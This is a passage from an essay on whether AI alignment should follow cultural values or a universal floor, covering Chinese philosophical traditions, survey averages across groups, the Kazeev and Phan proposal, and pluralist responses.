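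Chinese philosophy is just as mixed. The Mohists, early rivals of the Confucians, judged practices by whether they benefited everyone, and argued for equal concern for strangers and relatives. Their view is closer to utility maximisation than to Confucian role ethics. The Legalists advised rulers to govern by reward and punishment and to build up the power of the state, which a developer could cite in support of a ruthless maximiser.

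Traditions also change. The philosopher Tongdong Bai notes that modern China has had 150 years of anti-traditional movements. The Cultural Revolution attacked Confucius by name. A Chinese respondent's wish to connect with AI therefore doesn't necessarily come from the *Analects*. Recent economic growth or how companies advertise their products might explain it better.

There are also differences within countries. *Historical Sustenance Style and Social Orientations in China* reports that Chinese Mongolians are more independent than Han Chinese, and argues that comparisons of East and West have neglected such variation. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, African Americans fell between the other two groups on connection but were statistically indistinguishable from European Americans on control.

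The best reply is that averages can differ even if cultures have no fixed essence. Ge and colleagues say that their groups are "not essentialized or monolithic", and they look only for general patterns. Their figures show how much room this leaves for individuals. If answers in two groups follow bell curves with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the chance that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second is

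$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For connection, the Chinese respondent would score higher in about 79% of such pairs. For control, the European American would score higher in about 65%, which leaves roughly a third of pairs the other way round. These are approximations, since a five-point scale doesn't follow a bell curve exactly.

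The reply is enough to uphold the claim that cultures differ on average, but not to justify setting an assistant's values by its user's nationality. A company that did so would often be wrong about what an individual user wants, and could avoid the mistake by asking her. Averages are more useful for choosing a default, or for noticing that a design team in California has never considered an option that many people elsewhere would like.

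Schmer-Galunder has a related worry about her own discipline, anthropology. She acknowledges that anthropologists developed many of their concepts to serve colonial administration, and imposed categories on people who had no part in writing them. Labelling a billion people "relational" could repeat that mistake, even though the word is kinder. She proposes giving affected communities more authority to interpret their own values.

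### A shared floor or many values?

Some researchers think developers shouldn't align AI to cultural values at all. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that people's actual preferences often damage their societies. People reward agreement over correction, and in corrupt places they treat bribes as an ordinary way to get things done, so an AI aligned to local values there would help its users manage the bribes.

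Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that applies everywhere. The system's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Solving the problem never justifies breaking a constraint, although Kazeev and Phan accept that developers will have to be pragmatic about how strictly to enforce them. Language, manners and legitimate trade-offs between values can vary as long as the standard is met. They think people everywhere would endorse this on reflection, even if those people click on the flattering answer in the moment.

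Kazeev and Phan would allow much of what the Confucians want. The hospital's assistant could not tell the cancer patient a cheerful lie, but it could give her the careful answer, because they allow the choices about framing and timing that an honest clinician makes. If a student asks an AI teacher about a banned protest, they think the AI should decline to discuss it if the law requires that, and disclose the restriction where it can, but should not say anything false. If a government insists on the false statement, the developer must obey or leave the market.

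The floor doesn't replace harmony, however, because the user still sets the goal. In the river example, suppose the first farm's owner asks for the highest possible score for her own farm, and the law allows her to take the water. A competent, accurate, honest and lawful controller would pick plan P, which leaves her neighbour worse off. Harmony, Confucian improvement and Metz's constraint against harm were all meant to rule out that choice.

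People who share an aspiration can also mean different things by it. In the study by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, some of the people who asked for truthfulness wanted claims backed by experts, others wanted every side presented so that they could decide for themselves, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought models were suppressing. They would disagree about how a model should handle a dispute about vaccines. Whether a vaccine works is a matter of fact, but someone still has to choose which evidence the model relies on.

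Pluralists would rather let values vary and protect people's control over them. *Computational hermeneutics* argues that what looks like arbitrary bias to one group often gives meaning and value to another. *Culturally-attuned AI* proposes that a system learn its values from the culture where it operates, as a child does, instead of from a universal code. A care robot could then learn when to bow, but it could also learn local prejudices.

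In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by distinguishing consented guidance from "technocratic imposition". A user may authorise a system to hold her to her own long-term goals, but the developer may not choose those goals for her. They also want the system to remain safe, and they reject the view that it should satisfy whatever preference a user has. So they too set minimum constraints, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralists accept constraints. The two sides disagree mainly about how much these constraints should cover and whether they come first.

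Kazeev and Phan would probably disagree with a pluralist about a son who asks a hospital's AI assistant not to tell his mother her diagnosis. If she asks directly and the assistant deliberately gives her an incomplete answer to please him, it breaks Kazeev and Phan's rule of honesty, even if such silence is normal where the family lives. A pluralist could allow the incomplete answer if the mother had agreed beforehand that her family should hear bad news first.

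But pluralists want both individuals and communities to decide, and the mother may want to know while her community thinks she shouldn't. Letting her decide favours the independent view of the self, so it isn't neutral between cultures. It is still the safer default, because she can leave the decision to her family if she prefers, an option she loses if nobody tells her there is a decision to make.
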